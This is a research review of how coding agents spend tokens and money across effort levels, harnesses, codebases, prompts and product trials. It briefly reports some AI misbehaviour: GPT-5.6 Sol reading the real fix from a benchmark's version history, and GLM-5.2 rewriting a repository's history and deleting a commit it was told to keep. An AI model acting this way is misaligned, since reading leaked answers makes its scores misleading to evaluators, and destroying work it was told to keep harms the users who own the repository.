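Input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. With Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest expense in every phase, from setup to the final summary.

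On average, the run that used the most tokens of the four used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The earlier sample-size example assumed somewhat more variation than a twofold gap. The tasks that used the most tokens also varied the most from run to run.

The researchers then ranked each task's four runs by cost and compared success rates at each rank. Success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, success fell back among the runs that used more tokens. Their web summary, *How Do Coding Agents Spend Your Money?*, describes accuracy as degrading at higher cost, but the paper's main analysis shows only that it levels off.

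In the more expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files again much more often. Bai and colleagues suggest that this reflects inefficient searching. It may, but an agent also has good reason to reopen a file when its first fix fails a test, so some of the repetition may result from earlier problems.

The success rate can also stay flat as token use rises because two opposite effects offset each other. Some runs use few tokens because the agent stopped before finishing, and others use many because it got lost. Letting the first kind continue would solve more tasks, while cutting off the second would save tokens and lose few successes. A developer can't tell from the average which kind of run a new version has shortened.

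Longer projects show a similar pattern. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build browser games, the builds that became playable used 20% to 30% fewer tool calls than those that stalled. This held for every configuration tested. But a stalled build keeps generating tool calls until something stops it, so the stall may have caused the extra calls.

It is also hard to predict which tasks will use many tokens. Bai and colleagues compared each task's token use with expert estimates of how long it would take a person, and found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.32, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. About 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour.

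The models were not much better at predicting their own token use. Each one inspected the code and estimated its token count before starting the task. The best correlation with actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, and every model tended to guess too low. Sonnet 4.5 used about a third as many tokens to make the estimate as to do the task, and two older Claude models used more than twice as many.

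### Different models on the same tasks

GPT-5 used over 1.5 million fewer tokens per task than either Kimi K2 or Sonnet 4.5 in the same study. The models ranked in roughly the same order by token use on the 230 tasks they all solved and the 100 they all failed, so differences in which tasks each model could solve don't fully explain the gap. Most models used more tokens on the tasks they all failed. The increase was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but around 2 million for Kimi K2, which kept exploring and retrying without making progress.

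Kimi K2 used the most tokens and solved the fewest tasks. Among the other models, those that used more tokens generally solved more. Kapoor and colleagues also found that models with higher token use tended to be more accurate on six of their nine benchmarks. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a study of agent failures, found instead that across 13 configurations in one harness, those that used more tokens tended to fail more often, though the correlation of 0.50 narrowly missed statistical significance. Long attempts at difficult tasks could explain this link, according to the paper. The direction of the correlation probably depends on which models are in the sample, because including a strong model that uses many tokens makes high token use look beneficial.

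*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, counting steps instead of tokens. Studies usually find that longer runs fail more often, but when the paper compared different agents on the same task, those that took more steps succeeded more often. This shows that task difficulty had produced the link between longer runs and failure. It doesn't prove that extra steps help, because the agents that took more steps may also have had better models.

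Success was more closely related to what the agents did than to how many steps they took. Agents that gathered context before editing and put more effort into validation succeeded more often. On one task, a one-line fix in Django, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 took 37 and 36 steps in the same harness. Sonnet read the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit and tested it. GPT-4 found the right file but produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests, and failed.

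Agents can also reach nearly the same success rate with different amounts of work. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) identifies 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed clearly in the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring or the number of tests run. So a new version that does less work isn't necessarily worse.

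Newer model versions don't always take fewer actions. On 110 shared tasks, Claude Opus 5 averaged 47.6 actions, up from 33.2 for Opus 4.8, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8, down from 24.4 for GPT-5.4. Part of that drop may come from GPT-5.6 Sol doing more in each action, since it made more of its edits through short Python scripts.

### Changing only the effort

Two 2025 studies often cited as evidence that more reasoning makes agents worse don't really show that. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher effort brought no gain in 21 of 36 combinations, but that count includes ties as well as losses. If effort made no difference, at least half of the combinations would show no gain, so 21 suggests a weak effect more than a harmful one. "High" effort was also modest by current standards. For the Claude models, it meant a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens, compared with no reasoning. Only two of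 the nine benchmarks were in the study's software engineering category, and one of those was a set of competition problems.

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied about 4,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that models with higher "overthinking" scores solved fewer tasks. A second model read each run and rated, from 0 to 10, how much the agent relied on its own reasoning instead of trying things and looking at the results. The score doesn't measure tokens, because an agent could get a high score for planning at length but also for quitting early on the assumption that its fix would work.

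OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1% of tasks with reasoning effort set to high and 21.0% with it set to low. It also overthought less at high effort, with an overthinking score of 2.43 against 2.77. The high-effort runs cost $1,400 in total and the low-effort runs $400, so each solved task cost about 2.5 times as much at high effort.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on recent models. It tested eight models at different effort levels, with the same tasks, prompts and harness. For long coding tasks, the paper also analyses published runs from DeepSWE, which has four runs per task at each setting. The table compares three policies on DeepSWE's 113 tasks. Each policy allows a second attempt if the first fails, and the costs are averages per task.

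| Model | Low effort, then low again | Low effort, then xhigh | Xhigh effort, then xhigh again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3% solved, $0.03 | 57% solved, $0.31 | 71% solved, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35% solved, $0.61 | 65% solved, $1.69 | 72% solved, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% solved, $1.69 | 77% solved, $3.80 | 80% solved, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44% solved, $3.81 | 59% solved, $10.99 | 64% solved, $17.61 |

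All four models gained at least 20 points, which is too much to attribute to chance. So on long tasks, making a model work much less lowers its success rate, and the smallest model loses nearly all its successes. This is good evidence that the extra tokens are not mostly wasted.

The evidence from SWE-bench Pro is weaker because the original test environment includes the project's version history, which can contain the real fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked at that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh. Sun and colleagues therefore built a corrected version with the history removed and internet access restricted. On average across the eight models, moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised the success rate by 26 percentage points in the original environment but by only 8 in the corrected one. For Sol, the gain shrank from 16 points to zero.

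With one run on each of 44 tasks, the result for any single model is very uncertain. The scoring also counted any run that cost over $5 as a failure, which mostly affects high effort. But the drop in the average gain is large, and it affects whether savings carry over to real work. A developer's own project doesn't contain the fix for a bug that nobody has fixed yet, so a benchmark that contains the fix makes low effort look worse than it would be in real work. It would also make a new version look worse if that version saves tokens by not searching for the fix.

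Even where higher effort helps, much of the extra spending goes to tasks that didn't need it. On the SWE-bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, and the number of calls rose from about 15 to 28. A user who could identify those tasks in advance could run them at low effort and save money without solving fewer of them. But when Sun and colleagues asked models to choose their own effort level from the task description, the choices were not consistently better than random ones. This is consistent with the earlier study, in which models predicted their own token use poorly.

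Their alternative is to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if the first attempt fails. On Terminal-Bench, this policy raised Sol's success rate to 88.6%, from 83.0% when always using xhigh, and cost 17% less. However, the retry policy had two attempts and xhigh had one. The DeepSWE table gives both policies two attempts, and there the retry policy is cheaper but solves slightly fewer tasks. The retry policy also depends on a reliable way to detect failure. Benchmarks have hidden tests for this, but a software team may have to pay a reviewer to check the first attempt.

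Turning reasoning off altogether can increase the total cost of a run, even when it saves tokens at each step. On tasks that the small model GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Kimi K3, which wrote fewer tokens in total at low effort than with reasoning off and solved slightly more tasks.

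Raising effort further seems to help little when it is already high. Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi K3 on four benchmarks, one of them SWE-bench Verified. Raising the effort from low to high increased the success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%, but going from high to max added 800,000 output tokens across the tasks with no measurable gain. Sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high and 73 at xhigh, a difference that could easily be chance. A company could probably save a lot of tokens at the top settings without users noticing any loss, but cutting the same percentage at a low setting would be much riskier.

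Smaller studies vary in ways that mostly reflect their tasks:

- Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, credits effort with more reliable first attempts, but the study is observational.
- In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on financial spreadsheets, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.9 at low effort, 88.3 at high and 90.1 at max.
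- Two agents that built statistical models in *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) clearly used more tokens at higher effort, but improved on only some measures.
- Claude Opus 5 got full marks at all five effort levels on two coding tasks in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026). On one of them, the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest.

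The last paper warns against concluding that effort doesn't matter, since a model that already has full marks can't score higher. The same caution applies to token savings on easy benchmarks, where a new version of a model can skip a good deal of useful work and still pass.

### Whether tokens that change no code are wasted

Most of what a coding agent does leaves the code unchanged. In the runs described at the start, Sonnet 4.5 spent only about a third of its turns editing and debugging. Even an ideal agent couldn't save all the tokens used in the other turns, because it has to read the code to know what to edit and run tests to know whether the edit worked.

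Zeng and colleagues used a more careful definition, under which a token is wasted if removing it would not remove any useful work. They had an AI judge read complete runs by six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on coding, customer service and other tool-using tasks. The judge marked four kinds of waste:

- repeating information that was already in the conversation
- fetching the same unchanged information again
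- padding, such as announcing an action just before taking it
- detours, meaning exploration that looked reasonable at the time but turned out not to be needed

About 18% of output tokens fell into one of these groups, and most of those were detours. Trimming that output alone would save only a few percent of all tokens, as with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's shorter reasoning. Avoiding a detour or a repeated fetch would save more, because it would also remove a turn and its tool result.

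The researchers tested the judge's decisions by deleting text from Kimi K3's runs and letting the agent continue. On SWE-bench Verified, removing 14% to 20% of what the model had written so far, but keeping the detours, did not change the share of tasks solved. In another test, they removed repetition and padding from the model's reasoning at each turn, before it acted. This cut the reasoning by 41%, and the agent solved 89.5% of tasks, compared with 89.0% without deletions. Deleting all the reasoning lowered the figure to 73.0%.

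This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the text. But they deleted it only after the model had written it. Restating a plan may help a model work out its next sentence, and that sentence wasn't deleted. The experiment therefore shows that the agent didn't need to reread the text, which saves input, but not that a model trained never to write it would do as well. The experiment also didn't test removing detours, which made up most of the waste. An agent often can't know that a path leads nowhere until it has tried it.

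The judge can also label wasted tokens as useful. When the researchers cut off internet access, agents wrote far more because they kept trying to reach unavailable resources, but the measured share of waste fell because each retry looked reasonable on its own. Kimi K3 used extra tokens at max effort without measurable improvement, even though the judge considered most of them useful.

Kimi K3 made one recurring detour that was specific to SWE-bench Verified. It tended to write out a version of the project's original fix from memory and later abandon it. These half-remembered answers seem to have added tokens, whereas the first section suggested that a model that had seen the answers might use fewer tokens on this benchmark than on unfamiliar code.

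Checking is the hardest kind of work to classify as useful or wasted. Suppose a final test costs 5 cents and turns 3 failures in every 100 runs into successes. It changes nothing in the other 97 runs, so if we counted only the tokens that affected the code as useful, nearly all of this testing would look like waste. But in the earlier example with $2 runs, $20 reviews and a 50% acceptance rate, the test would lower the cost per accepted change from $44 to about $41.60.

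Badertdinov and Golubev ran Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and counted 31 actions per run at low effort and 54 at xhigh. More than half of the additional actions were exploring and reading. The share of runs in which the agent reviewed its changes after the last edit rose from 13% to 67%. Pointless activity after the last edit or passing test did not increase.

More checking doesn't always help. Sun and colleagues found that models checked their work more at higher effort, whether they solved the task at both effort settings or failed it at both. In one Terminal-Bench task, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had to remove sensitive data from a code repository. It passed at lower effort. At max effort it checked more, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit it was supposed to keep.

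Outside benchmarks, some useful work never leads to a code change. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers at one company, found that in weeks when engineers committed no code, they still used 77% as many tokens as in their average week. It estimated that 37% to 42% of tokens across the main groups of staff were not tied to code output. But in a survey, engineers who used the agents only for coding reported saving a median of 3 hours, while those who also used them for two or more other activities reported a median of 10. These savings are self-reported, and engineers who found the agents most helpful may have used them for more things. Even so, cutting all token use that doesn't lead to a commit would probably cut some of the work engineers value most.

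## Experiments that keep the model and change the tools, code or instructions

Every benchmark saving comes from a particular harness, set of codebases and way of describing the task. Researchers can measure how much these matter by keeping the model fixed and changing one of them. In such experiments, token use can vary several-fold while the success rate hardly changes.

A percentage saving can carry over even when token use changes a lot. If another harness doubles the tokens that both the old and the new version use, a 30% saving is still 30%. The percentage changes only if the new setting changes the two versions' token use by different proportions. For example, if the old version tends to reread files and a harness prevents this, the new version loses much of its advantage.

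### One model in several harnesses

The widest reported gap in token use is 70-fold, among three harnesses that ran the same model on the same task. The figure comes from ClawBeat's *Aider, Claude Code, and OpenClaw ran an identical model* (2026), a short summary of an article in The New Stack. Aider is an open-source coding tool, and OpenClaw is a general-purpose agent. The summary doesn't describe the task or give success rates, so one harness may have done more of the work than another.

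A very small task would also exaggerate the gap, because most of the tokens would come from the text a harness sends before any work begins. Systima's *Claude Code Sends 4.7x More Tokens Than OpenCode Before Reading Your Prompt* (2026) measured this text by recording every request from Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source harness. Systima is a consultancy that sells advice on cutting AI costs. When it asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a one-line reply, Claude Code sent about 33,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, and OpenCode sent about 7,000. With Claude Fable 5, the gap narrowed to 3.3 times, because Claude Code sends newer models a shorter prompt. On a task with several steps, Claude Code used fewer tokens overall than OpenCode because it grouped its tool calls into fewer requests.

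A customer's own setup can add to the starting text. In one production codebase, Systima found that the file of instructions for agents added about 20,000 tokens to every request. A file of that size would add 800,000 tokens to each run in the earlier 40-turn example. The terse model would still save the same number of tokens, but the saving would fall from 9% to 6% of the tokens and from 22% to 19% of the cost. A benchmark run without such a file would therefore slightly overstate the percentage saved.

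Researchers at Shandong University made the most careful comparison, reported in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026). They ran five models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and two of those models on 447 other tasks. Mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines of code and gives the model a single tool. With the same model, tasks and prices, the cost per task differed by up to a factor of three between harnesses.

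Success rates differed much less. On the 447 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent scored within two percentage points of each other, and the researchers could rule out a gap of more than five points. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of them, and so did rerunning the same harness. The paper, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), also covers Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, which solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

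The exception was OpenCode, which trailed by up to nine points on the larger set. On one model, about half of that gap was in runs where the model hit its output limit mid-step. Claude Code hit the same limit but told the model to continue. Even the five-point margin would be too loose for the team with $20 reviews in the earlier example.

Other comparisons also found large differences in tokens or cost and small ones in success:

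- Researchers at UC Berkeley and Arena tested seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi, a minimal harness with four tools. Fuentes Leone (2026), in *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness*, reports that Fable 5 passed about 97% of tasks in all three but cost twice as much in Claude Code as in Pi.
- Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times, while pass rates for the same model stayed within eight points.
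- imec, a Belgian research centre, gave two models 64 tasks in Codex, Claude Code and Pi. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 33, 32 and 32 of them, and Qwen3.8-27B solved 31, 33 and 28.

These studies mostly compare levels of token use, but the Shandong figures also show that the choice of harness can change which model looks cheaper. GLM-5.3-Flash cost nearly twice as much in Claude Code as in mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost slightly less in Claude Code, at 14.6 cents per attempt compared with 15.2, because it made 104 calls there and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. If GLM cost half as much as DeepSeek in mini-SWE-agent, the two would cost about the same in Claude Code.

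Two model versions from the same company probably differ less in how they respond to a harness than models from different companies do, but the harness still has an effect. For example, HERO's token saving was smaller when the trained model ran in mini-SWE-agent instead of Claude Code.

The harness can also greatly change the success rate when a task depends on remembering earlier steps. In an example outside coding, OpenAI kept one model's earlier reasoning in the conversation and compacted the history when it grew long. These changes raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

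### Untidy code

Benchmarks draw heavily on well-known open-source projects, while a company's own code may be much messier. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested whether messiness affects token use. They built six pairs of codebases that behave the same but differ in tidiness. For three pairs, agents made clean code messier by copying logic into several places, merging small functions into large ones and adding code that never runs. For the other three, agents cleaned up messy code. The existing tests still had to pass after the changes.

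The researchers then wrote 33 tasks and had Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempt each one ten times on each codebase in its pair, for 660 runs. The task descriptions named no files or functions, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself. Cleaner code did not change the pass rate, but the agent used 7% to 8% fewer tokens on it and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often.

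Both researchers work for SonarSource, which owns three of the codebases and sells the code analyser they used to define tidiness. The company therefore has an interest in showing that clean code saves money, but the reported saving is modest and the finding on pass rates doesn't help its case.

The effect of messy code in real projects could be larger or smaller than 7% to 8%. The researchers sent most tasks through the parts of the code where the two sides differed most, which would tend to enlarge the effect. They also discarded runs more than 50% away from the median for their task and side, almost 10% of the total. If messy code sometimes makes an agent go badly wrong, the 7% to 8% figure would leave out part of the effect.

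An 8% difference in token use is small compared with the differences between harnesses, so untidiness alone is unlikely to cancel a 30% saving unless it slows the new version down much more than the old one. Trivedi and Schmitt report results for only one model, so they can't rule that out.

### Shorter requests

In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) changed the task description instead of the code. Smékal wrote a full specification for each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks, with a user story, examples of correct behaviour, edge cases, requirements and assumptions, then removed sections to make shorter versions. The model, Kimi K3, attempted each task 15 times with each of 12 descriptions at each of three effort levels, for a total of 2,700 runs.

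Cutting the specification down to the user story raised the cost by 29.7% on average, with increases from 13% to 115% depending on the task. The agent took about 16% more turns, and its success rate did not measurably change. However, the model solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, which left little room for a better description to improve the success rate. On harder changes, a vague request could easily lower the success rate as well as raise the cost.

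A short description can be cheap. At low effort, the cheapest of the 11 realistic descriptions on four of the five tasks was just the output of the failing tests, which an engineer might paste in without comment. Among the individual sections, only the examples of correct behaviour clearly mattered, and removing them increased the number of turns by 7%. Removing the success criteria, which stated the same requirements in general terms, had no measurable effect. The agent seems to benefit from being told exactly which cases must work.

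The effect of leaving out the examples also depended on the effort setting. Kimi K3 took about 20% more turns without them at low effort but only 2% more at max, probably because at max it worked out the missing details anyway. A saving could therefore shrink when users write less precise requests. Suppose a new version behaves like the old one at a lower effort setting and takes 30% fewer turns when the request includes examples. If leaving them out added 20% to the new version's turns and 2% to the old version's, the saving would fall to 18%.

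Smékal also found that one cheap trial run made the cost of a new task much easier to predict. He used four tasks to estimate how cost varied with the description and effort level, then predicted the costs of the fifth. The typical error was 161% with no run on the new task and 36% after a single run, which cost 11 cents. A team could roughly estimate a task's cost by running each version once in the same way, but it couldn't detect a 10% saving because the costs of identical runs typically varied by about a third.

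### Other programming languages

SWE-bench Verified uses only Python projects, so its token counts may not apply to teams that work in other languages. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* ran five models on 100 programming-contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. The agents could see and run all the tests, and the analysis compared the languages problem by problem.

Every model used the most or nearly the most output tokens in OCaml, a less common language, with 1.28 to 1.69 times as many as in Python. Success rates were similar across languages, except that the small model Gemma 4 did much worse in OCaml. The agents wrote more in OCaml because they repeatedly produced programs that wouldn't compile. Some solved the problem in Python first and translated the answer.

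GLM-5.2 used 34% more output tokens in Java than in Python, while Gemma 4 used about 15% fewer, though Gemma's reduction could be due to chance. If GLM used 30% fewer tokens than Gemma in Python, it would use about 10% more than Gemma in Java at these ratios. So a saving measured in Python can disappear in another language even when both models still solve the problems.

Contest problems require little of the searching and reading that agents do in a large codebase, and the study counted only output tokens. In a real Java project, reading files may account for most of the cost, which would shrink the difference between models. A company that works mainly in one language can check by comparing versions on its own code.

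### FlowPlan

Researchers have also changed the tools around a model specifically to save tokens. FlowPlan, which appeared earlier as an example of how savings compound, gives Claude Code a simplified view of a function and a way to decide when a fix is finished. It works in four steps:

1. The agent asks for a graph of the function that it suspects. One type of graph shows the order in which pieces of code can run and the conditions that lead to each. The other shows where each value comes from and where the code uses it. The agent marks the part that it thinks is wrong.
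2. It records the change it intends to make in terms of the graph, such as adding a check before a certain line runs.
3. It edits the code. FlowPlan rebuilds the graph and compares the actual change with the plan. If they don't match, the agent can try one more edit and then revise the plan once.
4. Before stopping, it checks the whole plan and looks for changed functions that the plan didn't mention.

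The agent can stop once the match succeeds, so it skips much of the rereading and testing that Claude Code otherwise does after an edit. But a match shows only that the agent made the change it planned, and that change can be wrong if the agent misunderstood the bug.

Sepidband and colleagues ran each task once, at low effort. The table gives their results for the first type of graph. The costs are estimated by applying Anthropic's usual price ratios to their token counts, including the charge for storing text in the cache.

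| Model and benchmark | Solved without FlowPlan | Solved with FlowPlan | Change in tokens | Estimated change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | 43.0% | 46.8% | −53% | −35% |
| Haiku 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 61.0% | 58.7% | −68% | −51% |
| Haiku 4.5, security fixes | 29.0% | 30.8% | −32% | +16% |
| Sonnet 5, SWE-bench Pro | 52.5% | 56.3% | −28% | −15% |
| Sonnet 5, SWE-bench Verified | 73.9% | 70.6% | −27% | −13% |
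| Sonnet 5, security fixes | 37.9% | 42.0% | −6% | +8% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant, though the tests were small. Cost savings are smaller than token savings because FlowPlan mostly removes cheap cached input. On the security fixes, FlowPlan more than doubled Haiku's output and added new text to the cache. Because those runs were already short, the token total still fell but the cost probably rose.

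The same results show that a harness can change how many tokens a better model saves. In ordinary Claude Code, Sonnet 5 used 76% fewer tokens than Haiku 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. With FlowPlan, it used only 46% fewer, because FlowPlan had already removed much of the work that Haiku did and Sonnet didn't. On the security fixes, Sonnet used 11% fewer tokens than Haiku in ordinary Claude Code but 23% more with FlowPlan. The step from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 5 is larger than most upgrades, but with smaller upgrades too, a customer whose harness already prevents wasted work saves fewer tokens by switching to a model that avoids it.

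Sepidband and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, which forbids the agent to run any code. With Sonnet 5 on SWE-bench Verified, this cut tokens by 44%, more than FlowPlan did, and the share of tasks solved went from 73.9% to 75.2%. The token count doesn't include testing the finished code, which the benchmark does with hidden tests, or fixing any failures. A software team would have to do both.

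### TokenEconomizer

FlowPlan treats each task separately, but a team usually works on the same codebase for months. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenEconomizer*, describe a tool from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley that learns from an agent's earlier tasks in a codebase. It leaves the model and the harness's code alone and makes three kinds of change from outside:

- It adds short instructions about the codebase, such as how to run its tests. An instruction enters the prompt only after several earlier tasks have confirmed it, and later evidence can remove it.
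- It removes the definitions of tools that the agent doesn't use. In 60 trial runs, each call listed 23 tools, but no codebase needed more than seven.
- It watches for runs that have got stuck. If a run repeats an error or lasts much longer than past successes, a second model judges whether it is still making progress. TokenEconomizer first tells a stuck agent to try something else and stops it only if the problem continues.

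The researchers tested it on 277 tasks from six Python projects, in Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Counting the cost of TokenEconomizer's own model calls, it cut the average cost per task by 18.4% to 30.9%, depending on the harness and model. The success rate rose in four of the five combinations and fell by one point in the other. For two models in Claude Code, the researchers' figures allow a comparison with a reduction in effort that saved a similar amount:

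| Model | Method | Change in cost | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | High effort, unmodified | – | 74.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | Medium effort | −26.6% | 70.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | High effort with TokenEconomizer | −23.6% | 76.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | High effort, unmodified | – | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Low effort | −31.0% | 70.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | High effort with TokenEconomizer | −30.9% | 73.0% |

For Sonnet 5, the six-point difference between the two ways of saving is probably too large to be chance, since each figure comes from three runs of all 277 tasks. The difference for Opus 4.8 is less certain. Saving about a quarter can therefore clearly reduce quality or cause no visible loss, depending on which work the agent stops doing.

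Savings also varied between codebases, from 5.2% to 40.1% across the 30 combinations of project, harness and model. In Claude Code, TokenEconomizer initially raised the cost on five of the six projects because it had nothing to learn from, but by the sixth task it had reduced the total cost on all of them. A benchmark that starts each task without anything learned from earlier ones can't measure these savings, so a team that stays with one codebase could save more than such a benchmark suggests.

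TokenEconomizer learned how long a successful run should be from the benchmark's own grades, which made this part of the test easier than real work. A team would need another signal, such as whether a reviewer accepted the change. The test also used only separate bug fixes. The researchers expect long sessions with a user to offer more experience to reuse, but they haven't tested this.

A tool that reuses experience can save tokens partly by turning failures into successes. *Evolver* (2026) describes another such tool, which cut tokens by 24% across 320 paired runs. In the 265 pairs where the agent succeeded both with and without the tool, the saving was 18%. More than half of the tokens saved came from the other 55 pairs, where at least one run failed. A team whose agents rarely fail would probably save closer to 18%.

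### Add-ons with large advertised savings

Some simpler add-ons are advertised as cutting tokens by 60% to 98%. Such a figure can be accurate for the text an add-on compresses but overstate the savings on the whole bill. In the 40-turn example, where tools return 1,500 tokens per turn, compressing half of that text by 80% would reduce the whole run's tokens by 20% and its cost by 15%. If the agent then needed six extra turns to recover something the compression removed, both savings would disappear.

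Li, Xu and colleagues tested two popular open-source add-ons on their 277 tasks. RTK compresses command output, and RepoMap gives the agent an outline of the codebase. RTK cut costs by 8.9% with Sonnet 5 in Copilot CLI but raised them by 4.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. RTK raised costs in 12 of the 30 combinations, and RepoMap in 15. An average over several projects could therefore show a small saving even if nearly half of the teams paid more.

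Compression works better when it doesn't alter text that an agent needs word for word. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes an early filter for the company's own harness that shortened the list of code changes. GitHub removed it after agents kept reopening the original. *Cutting the Coding Agent Bill* (2026), from the software company Marmelab, reports on tests of five add-ons, including RTK, on a product in which a team of agents adapts customer-management software to a user's requests. Some add-ons cut Marmelab's costs sharply, and others made things worse.

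## What live use shows: product trials and session records

Benchmarks can show that a compression tool backfires, but not how people will use an agent after a change. To find out, companies run A/B tests, which randomly give users one of two versions of a product. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the change. In 2026, GitHub and Cursor published results from A/B tests of their own products. The tests that reported agents' token savings changed the harness, not the model.

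### GitHub's changes to Copilot

GitHub tests possible changes on benchmarks, then tries the most promising ones on users of its command-line agent, Copilot CLI. One change affected the tool that agents use to read files. The tool put a number in front of every line because older editing tools used those numbers to find where to edit. Current tools match the surrounding code instead, so the numbers were no longer useful for normal editing, but they still added tokens to every file the agent read.

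Removing the numbers cut the cost of running the model by roughly 5% on benchmarks and the average daily cost per user by about 3% in the live trial. The success rate on benchmarks stayed within its usual variation between runs, and failed edits did not increase. GitHub detected no material regression in quality or satisfaction among users, but it didn't publish the trial's size or margins of error, so a small loss remains possible.

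The 3% and 5% savings measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show that 60% of the saving carried over. The 5% compares the cost of the same benchmark work with and without line numbers, while the 3% compares what an average user spent in a day, which also depends on how much work people give the agent. If the change saved 5% on every task and users ran 2% more tasks, their daily cost would fall by 3.1%, even though the whole saving had carried over. Alternatively, users' tasks may involve less file reading than the benchmarks do, so line numbers made up less of the bill. GitHub's figures don't show which explanation is right, and with savings this small, chance could also account for part of the gap.

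A result from another GitHub product, Copilot code review, is closer to a like-for-like comparison because it holds the amount of work fixed. The agent comments on a proposed change, and removing line numbers cut the average number of prompt tokens per review by about 5%, though this figure counts tokens rather than cost.

### Savings that disappeared and faults that tests missed

Benchmarks did lead GitHub to reject RTK, the add-on that compresses command output, before it reached users. RTK made some tool responses shorter, but when the missing text mattered, the agent reopened the original output or ran the command again. On average, tasks used more tokens and took longer, while the completion rate held steady.

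GitHub then built a more cautious compressor. It leaves source code and the output of arbitrary scripts unchanged, groups search results without dropping any, and shortens only repetitive logs from jobs such as builds and tests. The agent can still open the full original. It almost never did so on benchmark tasks, which suggests that the compressor was removing text the agent didn't need. In a live trial, the compressor reduced usage, measured in GitHub's AI Credits, by 5.5%.

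A shorter prompt caused a problem that the benchmarks did not catch. Copilot has a tool for starting several specialised agents at once, and GitHub had Copilot rewrite the tool's instructions to about half their length. The new version passed the offline tests, but in the live trial, agents that should have worked in parallel ran one after another. The rewrite had turned cautious advice about parallel work into a strict rule. Developers have to wait longer when agents take turns, but a test of token use and task success can easily miss this because the agents may use no more tokens and write the same code.

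GitHub stopped the trial, wrote a test for the missing behaviour and replaced the rule with one short sentence that let the model decide. The final prompt saves about 1,300 tokens per turn, or 1.8% of a session's prompt tokens. Cost per active hour fell 2.9%.

Another change removed whole turns. When a background job finished, the harness used to notify the agent without including the result, so the agent needed one call to fetch it and another to act on it. Copilot now delivers the results of several finished jobs together, which cut usage by 2.3%. Added together, the savings from all four changes would be about 14%, though GitHub warns that they may not be fully additive.

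Some changes help one product and hurt another. Tighter instructions for the file tools worked well in code review, but when GitHub tried a similar set in Copilot CLI, they raised the cost and GitHub dropped them. Removing line numbers and compressing logs saved tokens in both products. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that savings from deleting unused text carry over more reliably than savings from changing what the agent does. A new model version also changes what the agent does, so any savings from an upgrade may carry over less reliably too.

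### Cursor's 47% and 7%

Cursor, whose code editor includes an agent, reported in September 2026 that several months of changes to its harness had cut users' token costs by 7% without reducing quality. According to Yee's *Improved token efficiency for longer agent runs*, some parts of the input shrank by much more. Cursor removed about 66% of its system prompt, the standing instructions it sends with every request, because newer models no longer needed many of the warnings. It also stopped sending full descriptions of its less common built-in tools, which cut the tokens used for tool descriptions by 60%.

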